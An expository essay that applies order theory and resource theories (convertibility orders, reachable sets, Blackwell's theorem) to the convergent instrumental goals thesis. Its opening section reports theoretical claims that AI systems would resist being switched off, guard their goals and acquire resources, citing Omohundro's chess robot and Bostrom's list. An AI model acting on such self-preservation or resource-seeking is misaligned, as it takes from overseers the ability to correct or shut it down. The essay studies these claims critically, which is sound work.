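# Ranking States by Instrumental Usefulness: Resource Theories, Convertibility Orders and Convergent Instrumental Goals

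## Convergent instrumental goals and the idea of an order

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. In this literature, an agent is anything that picks its actions to bring about some result, whether a person, a company or a computer program. A violinist may want to play Bach well for its own sake, and want rosin, a free evening and a healthy left hand because she needs them to play. A goal can be both final and instrumental. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, and they also need to stay alive to do nearly anything else they care about.

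Some instrumental goals seem to serve a very wide range of final goals, and these are called convergent instrumental goals. Money, for example, helps the violinist, and it would also help someone who wanted to sail round the world or cure a disease. Much of the writing about convergent instrumental goals comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains that these goals are of practical interest because an observer who knows nothing about a machine's final goals could still predict some of its instrumental goals, provided the machine is minimally competent at choosing means.

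### The convergence thesis

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

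His best-known illustration, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, is a robot that only plays chess. The robot will resist being switched off, even without a fear of death, because it plays no more games once it is off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own measure. Omohundro argues similarly that having more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) helps with almost all goals.

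Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis the wording that later authors usually quote. He calls an instrumental value convergent when attaining it would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, and lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can often help achieve that goal if it still exists then.

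Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't feel an urge to file tax returns, but filing them serves nearly all their ends by keeping them out of trouble. Resources are similarly useful, even to an agent with modest aims. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using matter and energy to check that it really has 32, as long as no other available action has higher expected utility.

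He also hedged the thesis more than its popular versions do. Once a sea squirt larva has attached itself permanently to a rock, it has little need for part of its brain and digests it. An agent with reliable advisers may not care to know much itself. Handloom weavers had sound reasons to oppose the mechanical loom, although it was the better technology. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that cannot do it easily, and if an agent arrives late, its rivals may have already taken everything within reach. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, states explicitly that such claims are about what holds by default or in most cases. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, however many other goals the timber would serve.

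Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines: "Goal Realization", that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit", that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first without further argument, because an agent usually cares about several things at once and may choose not to use a useful means for the sake of something else. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to support the much stronger claim behind fears of catastrophe, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A ranking of states by their usefulness bears directly only on Goal Realization.

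### The comparison inside the thesis

Calling something useful for a goal tells us little unless we know what the alternative is. Each of the examples compares two things. The chess robot is better placed switched on than switched off, and Omohundro's sentence about resources compares having more of them with having fewer. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco and is offered one plane ticket for $20,000 and another for $400. If getting there is all that counts, buying the expensive ticket is better than staying at home, but worse than buying the cheap one.

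The claim that "money is useful for almost any goal" compares two states that are alike except that the agent has more money in one of them. (A state is the whole situation an agent is in, including what it holds, what it knows and what it can do.) For almost any goal, the richer state serves that goal at least as well as the poorer one. This gives a relation between two states, "this one is more instrumentally useful than that one", that doesn't refer to any particular goal, such as winning at chess or making paperclips.

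Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom states the thesis in this reconstructed form, which exposes a gap in the lists they give. The lists are enough to rank two states that differ in one respect, such as rich and poor, or alive and dead, but not two states that each have something the other lacks, such as being rich in prison and being penniless but free. The question of which of these is more useful may or may not have an answer. Order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies comparisons in general, provides a way to describe rankings without assuming that every such question has one.

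### Orders on a ring of keys

Suppose a building has three locked doors, to the cellar, the office and the attic, and each state is a ring of keys. Then A ≥ B means that ring A opens every door that ring B opens.

This relation is reflexive, meaning that A ≥ A always holds, because every ring opens the doors it opens. It is also transitive, meaning that A ≥ B and B ≥ C together give A ≥ C, because if A opens everything B opens, and B opens everything C opens, then A opens everything C opens. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) defines a preorder as a relation with both properties. As Baez (2018) puts it in *Lecture 3*, any reasonable way of deciding when one thing is "better" than another, in a well-defined sense, yields a preorder.

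Two different key rings, A and B, may open exactly the same doors, for instance if one carries a spare office key. Then A ≥ B and B ≥ A both hold, so the rings tie. *An alternative Gospel of structure* (Coecke, 2013) uses the example of ordering goods by price, where many different goods tie. Mathematicians often prefer partial orders, which are preorders without ties between different things, but the choice matters little because one can always treat tied things as one.

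If ring A has only the cellar key and ring B has only the attic key, neither opens every door the other opens. Neither A ≥ B nor B ≥ A holds, so the rings are incomparable. Incomparable rings differ from tied rings in how a small improvement affects their order. If two tied rings open only the office, adding the attic key to one makes it strictly higher, meaning that it is at least as high as the other but the other is not at least as high as it. Adding the office key to ring A leaves it incomparable with ring B, because it still does not open the attic.

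Incomparable pairs are fairly common, even in a building this small. Ignoring spares, three keys make eight possible rings, counting the empty one, and therefore 28 pairs of rings. One ring is higher in 19 of these pairs, and the other nine pairs are incomparable.

A total order is a preorder with no incomparable pairs. For example, a hotel guest's key card might open one room, the cleaner's card every room on that floor, and the manager's card every room in the hotel. These cards form a total order because, of any two, one opens every room the other opens. Baez and Coecke allow no ties in a total order, whereas Fong and Spivak require only that every two elements be comparable. The looser sense is the right one for usefulness, since two quite different states might well be equally useful.

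An upper bound of two states is a state that is at least as high as both. It may be one of the two states, and it need not be the lowest upper bound. For example, the ring with both the cellar and attic keys is an upper bound of the cellar ring and the attic ring, and so is the ring with all three keys. A directed order is a preorder in which any two states have an upper bound.

That last allowance is why every total order is directed. For any two states A and B in a total order, either A ≥ B or B ≥ A. If A ≥ B, then A is an upper bound of the pair, because A ≥ A also holds. If B ≥ A, then B is an upper bound for the same reason.

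A directed order need not be total, as the keys show. If the keys from any two rings are put together on one ring, it opens every door that either of them opened, so the order on all eight rings is directed. It is not total, because the cellar ring and the attic ring are incomparable. The ring that combines their keys ranks above both, but that doesn't settle which of the two is better to have.

Directedness can fail too. Suppose the caretaker allows each person exactly one key. The possible states are then the cellar key, the office key and the attic key, and no state is at least as high as two of them. Fong and Spivak use the same pattern, three elements with no relations between different ones, as an example of a preorder in which a pair has no upper bound. The doors and the way of comparing rings have not changed, but a ring with two keys is no longer possible, and an upper bound has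 to be a state the agent could actually be in.

### How well a state serves a goal

An attempt to open a door either succeeds or fails, but most goals can be met to different degrees, and most actions have uncertain results. "Serves this goal at least as well" therefore needs a measure, which decision theory provides. A utility function represents an agent's final goal by giving each final outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by that outcome's probability.

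The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. If the person is indifferent between this lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok also has a utility of ¾. The scale is arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences. So we can't add a state's usefulness for the violinist to its usefulness for the chess robot without a further assumption that puts both on a common scale.

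Tarsney connects this to states. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy the agent might follow from a given point yields a lottery, so each point offers a set of lotteries. If L(A) is the set on offer in state A, the value of A for an agent with utility function u is the expected utility of the best lottery in the set:

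u(A) = the maximum of u(l) over all lotteries l in L(A).

State A serves the goal u at least as well as state B when u(A) ≥ u(B).

This assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The assumption concerns how the agent chooses means and leaves its final goals open. Omohundro defended it by pointing to the losses of agents that violate it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own preferences. Bostrom found a related argument about bets less convincing, because an agent that meets no cunning bookmakers loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs. Tarsney also doubts that such arguments show that every well-optimised agent is an expected utility maximiser, but adopts the assumption as the standard one in the field.

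Under this assumption each agent has a total order on states, because any two numbers can be compared. (Whether rationality requires this much is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.) A ranking shared by several agents can have gaps even when each agent's own ranking has none. For example, an agent who wants only something in the cellar ranks the cellar key above the attic key, while an agent who wants only something in the attic ranks them the other way round, so they share no ranking of the two keys.

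Given a set of states and a class of final goals, which relation A ≥ B on the states should we read as "A is at least as instrumentally useful as B"? A is then more useful than B when A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not. One candidate is the usefulness order, in which A ≥ B when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every goal u in the class. Another candidate, defined without reference to goals, is that A ≥ B when the agent can turn A into B without using up any other resource. We can also ask whether the chosen relation is total, directed but not total, or not directed.

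## Free operations and the conversion of one state into another

Scientists have long ranked things by what one can make from them. Alchemists wanted to know which metals could become gold, and Carnot asked how much work one can extract from two bodies at different temperatures. In *A mathematical theory of resources*, Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014) gave such questions a common mathematical form. In their framework, whether A is at least as good as B depends on which operations are freely available to an agent, not on what the agent wants. This makes the framework a promising way to rank states by instrumental usefulness. But they built it with physics and chemistry in mind, and they don't claim that it applies to an agent's whole situation.

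### From processes to an order

The construction starts with processes. A process takes one thing in and gives another out, as when a chemical reaction turns nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia. Two processes can run one after the other if the second takes in what the first gives out, and any two can run side by side. Preparing something from scratch also counts as a process, one whose input is nothing. (Mathematicians call a collection of systems and processes with these features a symmetric monoidal category.)

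Next, one chooses the free operations, which are the processes that the agent can carry out as often as it likes without using up any resources. Doing nothing must be free. If two operations are free, then doing them one after the other or side by side must be free too. In practice, people usually list a few free operations and then add everything that an agent could build from them.

One of the paper's examples is school geometry. The resources are figures on a sheet of paper, and the free operations are the usual compass-and-straightedge steps, such as drawing a line through two points or erasing a line. No sequence of these steps turns a blank sheet into a circle and a square of equal area. A sheet that already has such a pair is therefore a valuable resource, and someone who has it can construct many other figures.

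A ≥ B means that at least one free operation turns A into B. The ranking doesn't record how many such operations there are. The relation is reflexive because doing nothing is free, and transitive because one free operation followed by another is free. It is therefore a preorder, called the convertibility order. Coecke and colleagues regard this order as more fundamental than any monotone, which is a number that measures how valuable a resource is.

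One could also skip the operations and write down which states can become which. *Quantum Qomrades* (2025), a thesis on quantum resource theories, considers this approach and decides against it, because a list of conversions comes with no principle for deciding what belongs on it. The same objection applies to instrumental goals. Declaring without a reason that being rich ranks above being poor assumes part of what the convergence thesis was supposed to explain. To justify the ranking, one could point out that a rich agent can make itself poor by giving its money away, while a poor agent can't make itself rich so easily.

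### Wood and grain

The simplest example in Coecke and colleagues' paper is a theory of food, in which people hold apples and bananas and can only eat them. For an example with trade, suppose an agent holds w units of wood and g units of grain, both whole numbers, which we write as (w, g). Its free operations are discarding anything it holds, swapping 2 wood for 1 grain, and swapping 2 grain for 1 wood.

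What can (3, 0) become? The agent can keep its three units of wood, or throw some away to get (2, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 0). It can also swap two of them for grain, which gives (1, 1). It can't make a second swap from there, since each swap takes two units of the same good, but it can discard the wood and be left with (0, 1). So (3, 0) can become exactly six states:

(3, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

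This is the reachable set of (3, 0), the set of all states that free operations can produce from it.

An agent with one unit of wood can only keep it or throw it away, so the reachable set of (1, 0) is (1, 0) and (0, 0). Similarly, the reachable set of (0, 1) is (0, 1) and (0, 0). Neither state can become the other, so they are incomparable.

Trading back and forth loses goods. Four units of wood can be traded for two of grain, but those two can be traded back for only one unit of wood. Every swap and every discarded unit lowers the total number of units by one, so no two different holdings can each be converted into the other.

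Write R(A) for the reachable set of A. Then A ≥ B exactly when R(B) is contained in R(A), or in words, when everything reachable from B is also reachable from A. The proof takes two lines:

If A ≥ B, then A can become anything that B can become, by becoming B first, so R(B) is contained in R(A).

Doing nothing is free, so B is in R(B). If R(B) is contained in R(A), then B is also in R(A), and so A ≥ B.

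The argument assumes only that doing nothing is free and that doing one free operation after another is also free, so it applies beyond wood and grain. Every convertibility order therefore ranks states by the options they leave the agent, just as key rings are ranked by the doors they open. A state's options are the states it can become.

The comparison depends on which options each state has, so counting them can mislead. The states (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have four options, counting the option of staying put, yet neither can become the other. The state (0, 3) has six options, but it does not rank at least as high as (2, 0), which has four, because three units of grain can never become two of wood.

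When holdings are this small, one can find the reachable set by hand. The wood and grain example is what computer scientists call a Petri net, a list of goods together with rules that each use up some goods and produce others. *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012) notes that an algorithm can decide, for any finite list of goods and rules, whether one holding can become another.

### Adding holdings together

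Wood and grain have some structure that an order alone leaves out, since an agent can pool two holdings. Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, proposes that nearly any theory of resources should have the structure in his title. An ordered commutative monoid is a set with an order ≥, an operation + that combines two resources, and an element 0 that stands for having nothing. It satisfies these axioms:

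- x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z, and x + y = y + x
- 0 + x = x
- if x ≥ y, then x + z ≥ y + z

The order is reflexive and transitive, as before, and Fritz treats two resources as equal if each can become the other. The first line of axioms means that the grouping and order of the resources don't matter. The last axiom holds because an agent that can turn x into y can do so while leaving z alone. For example, (2, 0) ≥ (0, 1), and adding one unit of wood to both sides gives (3, 0) ≥ (1, 1). If x ≥ y and w ≥ z, then using the axiom twice gives x + w ≥ y + w ≥ y + z, so an agent can convert two things separately and pool the results.

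The last axiom is easy to break outside a model, because something nearby can interfere with a conversion. A burglar who can open a locked safe when alone may be unable to do it with a policeman beside him. Fritz makes the axiom hold for chemistry by imagining each molecule in its own box, so that nothing reacts until the chemist wants it to.

He deliberately leaves out an axiom that many people would add, that x ≥ 0 for every x, which means that anyone can get rid of anything without using up anything else. Nuclear waste is a clear counterexample. Water in chemistry is another, because reactions conserve atoms and so can't turn it into nothing. The wood-and-grain example avoids this problem only because its rules let the agent discard whatever it likes.

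Real agents can't throw away debts, injuries or criminal records. The claim that a richer state ranks at least as high as a poorer one therefore assumes that an agent can give up money without losing anything else.

Addition also makes less sense for whole situations than for holdings. For example, being in prison can't be added to being free. But the convertibility order and the result about reachable sets require only that operations can be done in sequence, so they still apply where addition doesn't.

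Fritz remarks that we can read x ≥ y as "x can substitute for y" instead of "x can become y". Suppose Alice can stand in for Bob at work when he is away, and Bob can stand in for Charlie. Then Alice can stand in for Charlie too, and she can stand in for herself, so this relation is also a preorder. Conversion changes the things themselves, while substitution changes only their use. Fritz doesn't need to distinguish the two, because the mathematics is the same. The distinction matters more for instrumental usefulness, because "A serves my goals as well as B would" is a claim about substitution, and it takes a further argument to show that it agrees with any claim about what A can become.

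### Whose operations are free?

The order depends on which operations are free, so it is fair to ask who chooses them. Gonda (2021), in *Resource Theories as Quantale Modules*, explains that an operation is free if we need not account for what it takes to perform it, whether for technological, fundamental or circumstantial reasons. He thinks resource theories are good at exposing the assumptions behind this choice. *A Study in Thermal* (2025), a paper on engines that run on quantum resources, mentions that a common reason for not treating some kinds of processing as free is that they take skill and specialised equipment.

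Agents differ in skill and equipment, so they can rank the same holdings of wood and grain differently. A hermit with no one to trade with can only discard things, so for him (w, g) ranks at least as high as another holding only if it has at least as much wood and at least as much grain. He therefore cannot compare (3, 0) and (1, 1), although the trader in the original example ranks (3, 0) higher. Someone who can swap wood and grain one for one ranks holdings by their total number of units, which gives a total order in which (1, 0) ties with (0, 1).

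New free operations never remove a relation from the order, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. They can rank states that were incomparable or turn a strict ranking into a tie. Suppose the trader can now get 3 wood for 1 grain. Two units of wood buy one of grain, which buys three of wood, and the trader can repeat this forever. Any holding with at least two units of wood or one of grain can then become any other such holding, so the order ranks them all as equal. Coecke and colleagues describe a similar collapse in quantum theory. If an agent can already perform every reversible operation and discard anything, the completely random state is the only type of state it can also have for free without making every process at least approximately free.

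Gonda's example of a disputed choice is entanglement, a kind of correlation between separate quantum systems. When two laboratories share an entangled pair of particles, physicists may count telephone calls between the laboratories as free, or they may forbid communication and allow only a shared list of random numbers drawn up beforehand. The two choices order states differently, so which of two states is more entangled depends on the choice. Counting calls as free makes sense for planning a quantum internet, since the ordinary internet already exists, but not for a Bell experiment, a test of quantum theory in which the two sides must not communicate.

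Knowledge matters in the same way. In the thought experiment of Maxwell's demon, a wall with a small door divides a box of gas. The demon knows the position and speed of every molecule, and opens the door at the right moments to let fast molecules into one side and slow ones into the other. This creates a temperature difference that the demon can use to extract work. An observer who knows only the volume, temperature and pressure can open and close the same door, but doesn't know when to do it. Del Rio, Krämer and Renner (2015) point out in *Resource theories of knowledge* that the demon and this observer can achieve different things with the same box and the same operations.

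Del Rio and her co-authors represent an agent's knowledge as the set of states it considers possible, so a smaller set means more knowledge. An agent that knows V can reach W if a single free operation takes every state in V to a state in W. In their words, "knowing more cannot hurt", because the same operation works for every state in any subset of V, so an agent that learns more can still reach W.

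Ignorance can increase the amount of wood a trader needs to guarantee herself grain. Suppose the market has two stalls, and one of them takes people's wood and gives nothing back. A trader who knows which stall is honest can turn 2 wood into 1 grain. A trader who doesn't know can't be sure of getting any grain with 2 or 3 wood. To be certain of 1 grain, she needs 4 wood, twice as much, so that she can sell 2 at each stall.

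The result that knowledge never hurts allows for ties, so what an agent learns may add nothing to what it can do. The result also assumes that learning changes only what the agent knows. That assumption fails for a witness to a murder, who may be worse off for what she saw because the murderer will treat her differently.

### One order for agents with different abilities

The convergence thesis is about agents with different final goals, and the convertibility order suits it well in one respect, because the order doesn't depend on an agent's goals. Two agents with the same abilities have the same order even if one wants to cure a disease and the other wants to spread it. But agents with different abilities may have different orders even if their goals are the same.

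One response is to keep only the operations that all the agents share. Del Rio and colleagues combine restrictions in this way, and note that any conversion possible under the combined restrictions is also possible under each of them separately. But a conversion that is possible under each restriction may be impossible under the combination. If one trader may sell only at the north market and another only at the south market, both can turn 2 wood into 1 grain, but they share no operation that does it. To find a ranking that all agents share, it is therefore better to work out each agent's order first and then keep the relations that appear in every one.

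Agents that work together may each have their own set of free operations. *Manipulating heterogeneous quantum resources over a network* (Ganardi, Son and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a network of such parties, these sets don't determine what the parties can do jointly for free, and that in general there is no largest joint set that contains all the acceptable ones.

Another response is to count abilities as part of the state, as the definition used here already does. Each holding gets a third entry recording whether the agent knows the way to the market, and the rule becomes "anyone who knows the way may swap". The same rules then apply to everyone, and the hermit and the trader are in different states of a single order. If forgetting is free, three units of wood with the knowledge rank strictly above three units without it. The ranking therefore covers cognitive enhancement, one of the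 items on Bostrom's list, as well as money.

Skills don't add up the way wood does. In an example from Coecke and colleagues, a group is as good at arithmetic or biology as its best member in that subject, so a second equally good biologist doesn't raise the group's level in biology. Proficiency is ordered in the same way as amounts of apples and bananas, but it combines differently.

### Actions that cost something

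An obvious objection is that no real action is free. Walking to the market takes time, carrying wood takes energy, and even deciding what to do takes some of both. If only free operations count, perhaps no state can become any other and the order is empty.

A million steps may together use a significant amount of a resource even if each step uses almost none. Ganardi and colleagues mention that not everyone requires a sequence of free operations to be free, and give as an example theories in which time is a resource. *Quantum Qomrades* has a similar caveat about cases where the number of operations matters.

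Redefining A ≥ B as "the agent can turn A into B within an hour" gives a relation that isn't transitive, so it isn't a preorder. Suppose each swap takes an hour. Then (4, 0) can become (2, 1) within an hour, and (2, 1) can become (0, 2) within an hour, but (4, 0) needs two hours to become (0, 2).

A better reply is to include the budget in the state. Let (w, g, t) be a holding together with the number of hours the agent has left. A swap now changes the holding and reduces t by one hour, waiting only reduces t by one hour, and discarding is instant. An operation is then "free" if it uses nothing beyond what the state already records. Sequences no longer cause trouble, because the second swap must use an hour from those left after the first. *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science* (2025), a review, describes a theory with a similar design. Its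 agents may attempt any operation on two quantum bits, but each agent can tolerate only a limited amount of fuzziness in the resulting state.

The reply preserves the order but leaves far fewer states comparable. With five hours left, an agent with three units of wood can reach (1, 1, 4) but not (1, 1, 5), since the swap takes an hour. So (3, 0, 5) and (1, 1, 5) are incomparable, although (3, 0) ranked above (1, 1) when swaps were free. If two states have the same time left, one can become the other only by discarding things, which is the hermit's order again. And if the cousin's one-for-one swaps take any time at all, one unit of wood and one unit of grain become incomparable instead of tied.

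Comparisons that depend only on loss still hold. An agent with more money and the same time left ranks at least as high as one with less, provided giving money away is instant. Comparisons that depend on trade or effort hold only if the higher-ranked state has enough extra time for that trade or effort, as in (3, 0, 5) ≥ (1, 1, 4). To record how much extra time is needed, one could replace the yes-or-no order with a function that gives the number of hours needed to get from A to B. Coecke and colleagues suggest a function of this general type for a different purpose, to measure how close an agent can get to B when it can't reach B exactly.

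Limits on computing time can also drastically change which conversions are possible. *Entanglement theory with limited computational resources* (Leone, Rizzo and colleagues, 2025) considers two laboratories that extract entanglement from many copies of a quantum state. For the basic type of state the paper studies, laboratories with unlimited computing power can extract enough entanglement to rebuild the copies without loss. If they can use only efficient procedures, the process is no longer reversible, and for some states they can extract almost none of the entanglement needed to make them. In the worst case, even a complete and compact description of the state doesn't help.

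### Resources and long-term options

Some writers on AI alignment have proposed an account of resources that fits this picture well. Agents are usually thought to want resources because resources give them more options. The writers build on this idea by describing resources as whatever limits the options an agent will have in the distant future, when most details of its present choices no longer matter.

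The standard illustration is a strategy video game with a finite map. Given enough time, a player can move her units anywhere, so their current positions make little difference to what she can do much later. She can also tear down a building and rebuild it elsewhere. That isn't free, but its only lasting effect is to leave her with fewer resources. Over a long game, her resources are the main limit on what she can do.

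The proposal describes each state by its reachable set, which is what the state can eventually become, and ignores any other difference between states. It also reduces the problem with budgets. Suppose the trader lives by a river that takes an hour to cross. Which bank she is on matters a great deal if she has one hour left, but if she has a thousand, she loses at most one by being on the wrong bank. Treating the crossing as free is then a small error, and the more time she has, the smaller the error is relative to that time.

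This works because the player can cross back. If the only bridge collapses behind her, the bank she is on permanently limits her options. The proposed definition then counts being on a particular bank as a resource, although nobody would ordinarily call it one. The proposal also sets aside goals that are about the details themselves, such as arranging tanks to spell out the player's name by nightfall, which depends on the exact position of each tank.

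## When convertibility matches usefulness for every goal

The convertibility order ranks state A at least as high as state B if the agent can turn A into B, while the usefulness order does so if A serves every goal in a given class at least as well as B. The two are easy to confuse because a state that can be turned into another is often at least as useful. If a farmer can swap her cow for a horse whenever she likes, without giving up anything else, the cow is at least as useful to her as the horse. Whether the two orders agree in general depends on which goals are in the class.

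### Goals about where the agent ends up

Suppose that every goal concerns only the state the agent ends up in, and let u(S) be the value the agent places on ending up in S. An agent that starts in A can end up anywhere in the reachable set R(A), so A serves the goal as well as the best state in that set does:

v(A) = the maximum of u(S) over all S in R(A).

For an agent that only wants grain, u is zero at (2, 0), because that holding contains no grain. But v is not zero there, because the agent can swap the wood for a unit of grain.

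If A ≥ B in the convertibility order, then A serves every such goal at least as well as B:

R(A) contains R(B), by the earlier result about reachable sets.

The maximum over a set never falls when the set grows, so v(A) ≥ v(B), whatever u is.

The converse holds if any state at all may be the thing an agent wants:

Suppose A serves every goal at least as well as B. One of these goals is "be in B", for which u(B) = 1 and u is 0 for every other state.

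An agent already in B achieves this goal by doing nothing, so v(B) = 1, and therefore v(A) is at least 1.

So some state in R(A) has a value of 1. Only B does, so B is in R(A), which means that A ≥ B.

With that class of goals, the two orders are the same. Gonda and Spekkens (2019) already provide most of the mathematics in *Monotones in General Resource Theories*. They call R(A) the "free image" of A and point out that ordering resources by conversion is the same as ordering their free images by inclusion. They define the "yield" of a function as its highest value in the free image, so v(A) is the yield of u. They use yields to measure resources, and treating u as an agent's final goal is an additional step.

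The converse relies on odd goals such as "be in (1, 0)", which means holding exactly one unit of wood and no grain. An agent with that goal would throw away a second unit of wood. Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" need not include such a goal. The first proof, however, works for any class of goals about end states. If an agent can turn A into B, we therefore know that A is at least as useful to it as B, even if we don't know which of those goals it has.

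### A cheque and its cash value

Suppose an agent holds a cheque for £100. The bank will cash it immediately and without a fee, and the shops take only cash. If the agent's goals concern only what it ends up buying, the cheque and £100 in cash serve every goal equally well, so they tie in the usefulness order. But the cheque ranks strictly higher in the convertibility order, because the agent can turn the cheque into cash and can't turn the cash back into the cheque.

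That may look backwards because the example excludes the good reasons most people have for preferring cash, such as the risk that the cheque will bounce. The converse fails here because the class contains only purchases, and the proof needs the goal "have the cheque". Adding the goal of a single collector who wanted the cheque for its signature would break the tie.

A smaller class of goals can also rank states that were incomparable, such as (2, 0) and (1, 1). If all that matters is how much grain the agent ends up with, both holdings lead to one unit, so they tie. Leaving goals out never removes a relation from the usefulness order, since there are fewer goals on which A could fall short. For goals about end states, the convertibility order is therefore the most cautious ranking available. Its relations all hold in the usefulness order for every smaller class, which may also add others.

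Ignoring some of the options restores the match for a smaller class of goals. Suppose that only the states in some set T are worth anything, and that an agent may want any one of them. Then A is at least as useful as B exactly when A can become every state in T that B can become. The proof is the same as before, but uses only the goals "be in S" for states S in T. In the cheque example, T contains the states in which the agent has made its purchases and the money is gone.

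Physicists have met a version of this problem in ranking correlations between distant measurements. A Bell inequality limits how strongly the results of such measurements can be correlated if an ordinary common cause explains them. *Quantifying Bell* (Wolfe, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) proves that violations of the standard Bell inequalities are enough to detect a non-classical correlation, but the sizes of those violations don't determine which correlations can be converted into which others.

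### Goals about final outcomes

In Tarsney's framework, each state A has a set L(A) of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can choose from. If free operations can turn A into B, an agent in A can make the conversion and then follow any strategy available from B. L(A) therefore contains L(B), so A is at least as useful as B for every utility function.

Conversely, suppose A serves every utility function at least as well as B, but L(B) contains a lottery l that L(A) lacks. An agent can randomize between any two of its strategies, so L(A) is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its lotteries. Since l is outside L(A), the hyperplane separation theorem gives a flat surface, or hyperplane, that separates l from L(A). The direction perpendicular to this surface gives a utility for each outcome such that l has higher expected utility than anything in L(A). B is therefore better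 than A for that utility function, which contradicts the assumption. Tarsney uses the same theorem to show that an agent with strictly more lotteries on offer is strictly better placed for at least some goals.

One state is therefore at least as useful as another for every utility function exactly when it offers every lottery the other offers. This does not guarantee that the first state can be converted into the second. For example, a cheque and its cash value offer the same lotteries over purchases, but they are not convertible in both directions. Usefulness for every goal matches convertibility only if the final outcomes include a record of everything that distinguishes one state from another.

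Tarsney applies the comparison to survival. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival is at least as useful as death for every goal. He admits that this is somewhat idealised. He also considers the stronger case in which L(B) lies entirely inside L(A), away from the edge. A is then strictly better for every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. Whatever lottery such an agent would choose from B, L(A) contains one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. More money or energy might improve an agent's position in this way, at least approximately. But Tarsney thinks real choices rarely if ever fit either pattern, since most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open.

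### Blackwell's theorem

The best-known match between conversion and usefulness concerns information. In statistics, an experiment is any source of evidence, such as a medical test, whose results have known probabilities in each possible case. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied a ranking that Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had introduced, in which one experiment ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as useful for every decision.

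A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a payoff for each action in each possible case. For example, a doctor sees a test result and then decides whether to treat a patient who is either ill or healthy. Test A is at least as useful as test B if, for every decision problem and every initial belief about the patient, her best expected payoff with A is at least as high as with B.

The conversion is called garbling. Imagine a clerk who receives the result of test A and passes on a result of his own. He may use dice, but he never sees the patient, so his choice can depend only on the result he received. B is a garbling of A if some rule for the clerk makes his reports exactly as probable, in each case, as the results of B. If Q and P are tables of probabilities for A and B, with a row for each case and a column for each result, this means that

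P = QM

for some table M whose entries are not negative and whose rows each add up to 1.

Blackwell's theorem is that A is at least as useful as B for every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell proved that a garbled test is never more useful than the original, but he proved the converse only when there are two possible cases, such as ill and healthy, and wrote that the general answer was unknown. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that limit. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) presents the theorem as a result about static problems, in which the agent decides only once.

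One direction is easy to prove, because a doctor who has test A can garble the result herself and then do whatever she would have done with test B. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) describes the other direction as much more difficult. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a short proof that uses an intermediate condition, that any behaviour possible with B is also possible with A, where "behaviour" means the probability of each action in each case.

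Suppose some behaviour is possible with B but not with A. The flat-sheet argument then gives a decision problem for which B is more useful than A. So if A is at least as useful as B for every decision problem, every behaviour possible with B is also possible with A.

Now suppose the actions are "announce a positive" and "announce a negative". With B, the doctor can announce B's result. So with A she can make announcements with the same probabilities, and doing so garbles A into B.

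The announcements serve the purpose that the goal "be in B" served earlier. But payoffs in a decision problem depend only on the action and the patient's condition, so nobody values having test B's result for its own sake. This class of goals leaves out "be in B", as the class of purchases left out "have the cheque", yet it still contains enough goals for usefulness to match conversion. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists the intermediate condition as a third equivalent way to state the theorem.

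### Two pairs of tests

Suppose one test is right 90% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike, and another is right 80% of the time. The clerk can turn the first into the second by flipping its result with probability 1/8. His report is then right if the test was right and he left it alone, or if the test was wrong and he flipped it:

0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.7875 + 0.0125 = 0.8.

The 90% test is therefore at least as useful for every decision. By the same calculation, converting the other test into the 90% test would require a flip probability of −1/6, which is impossible.

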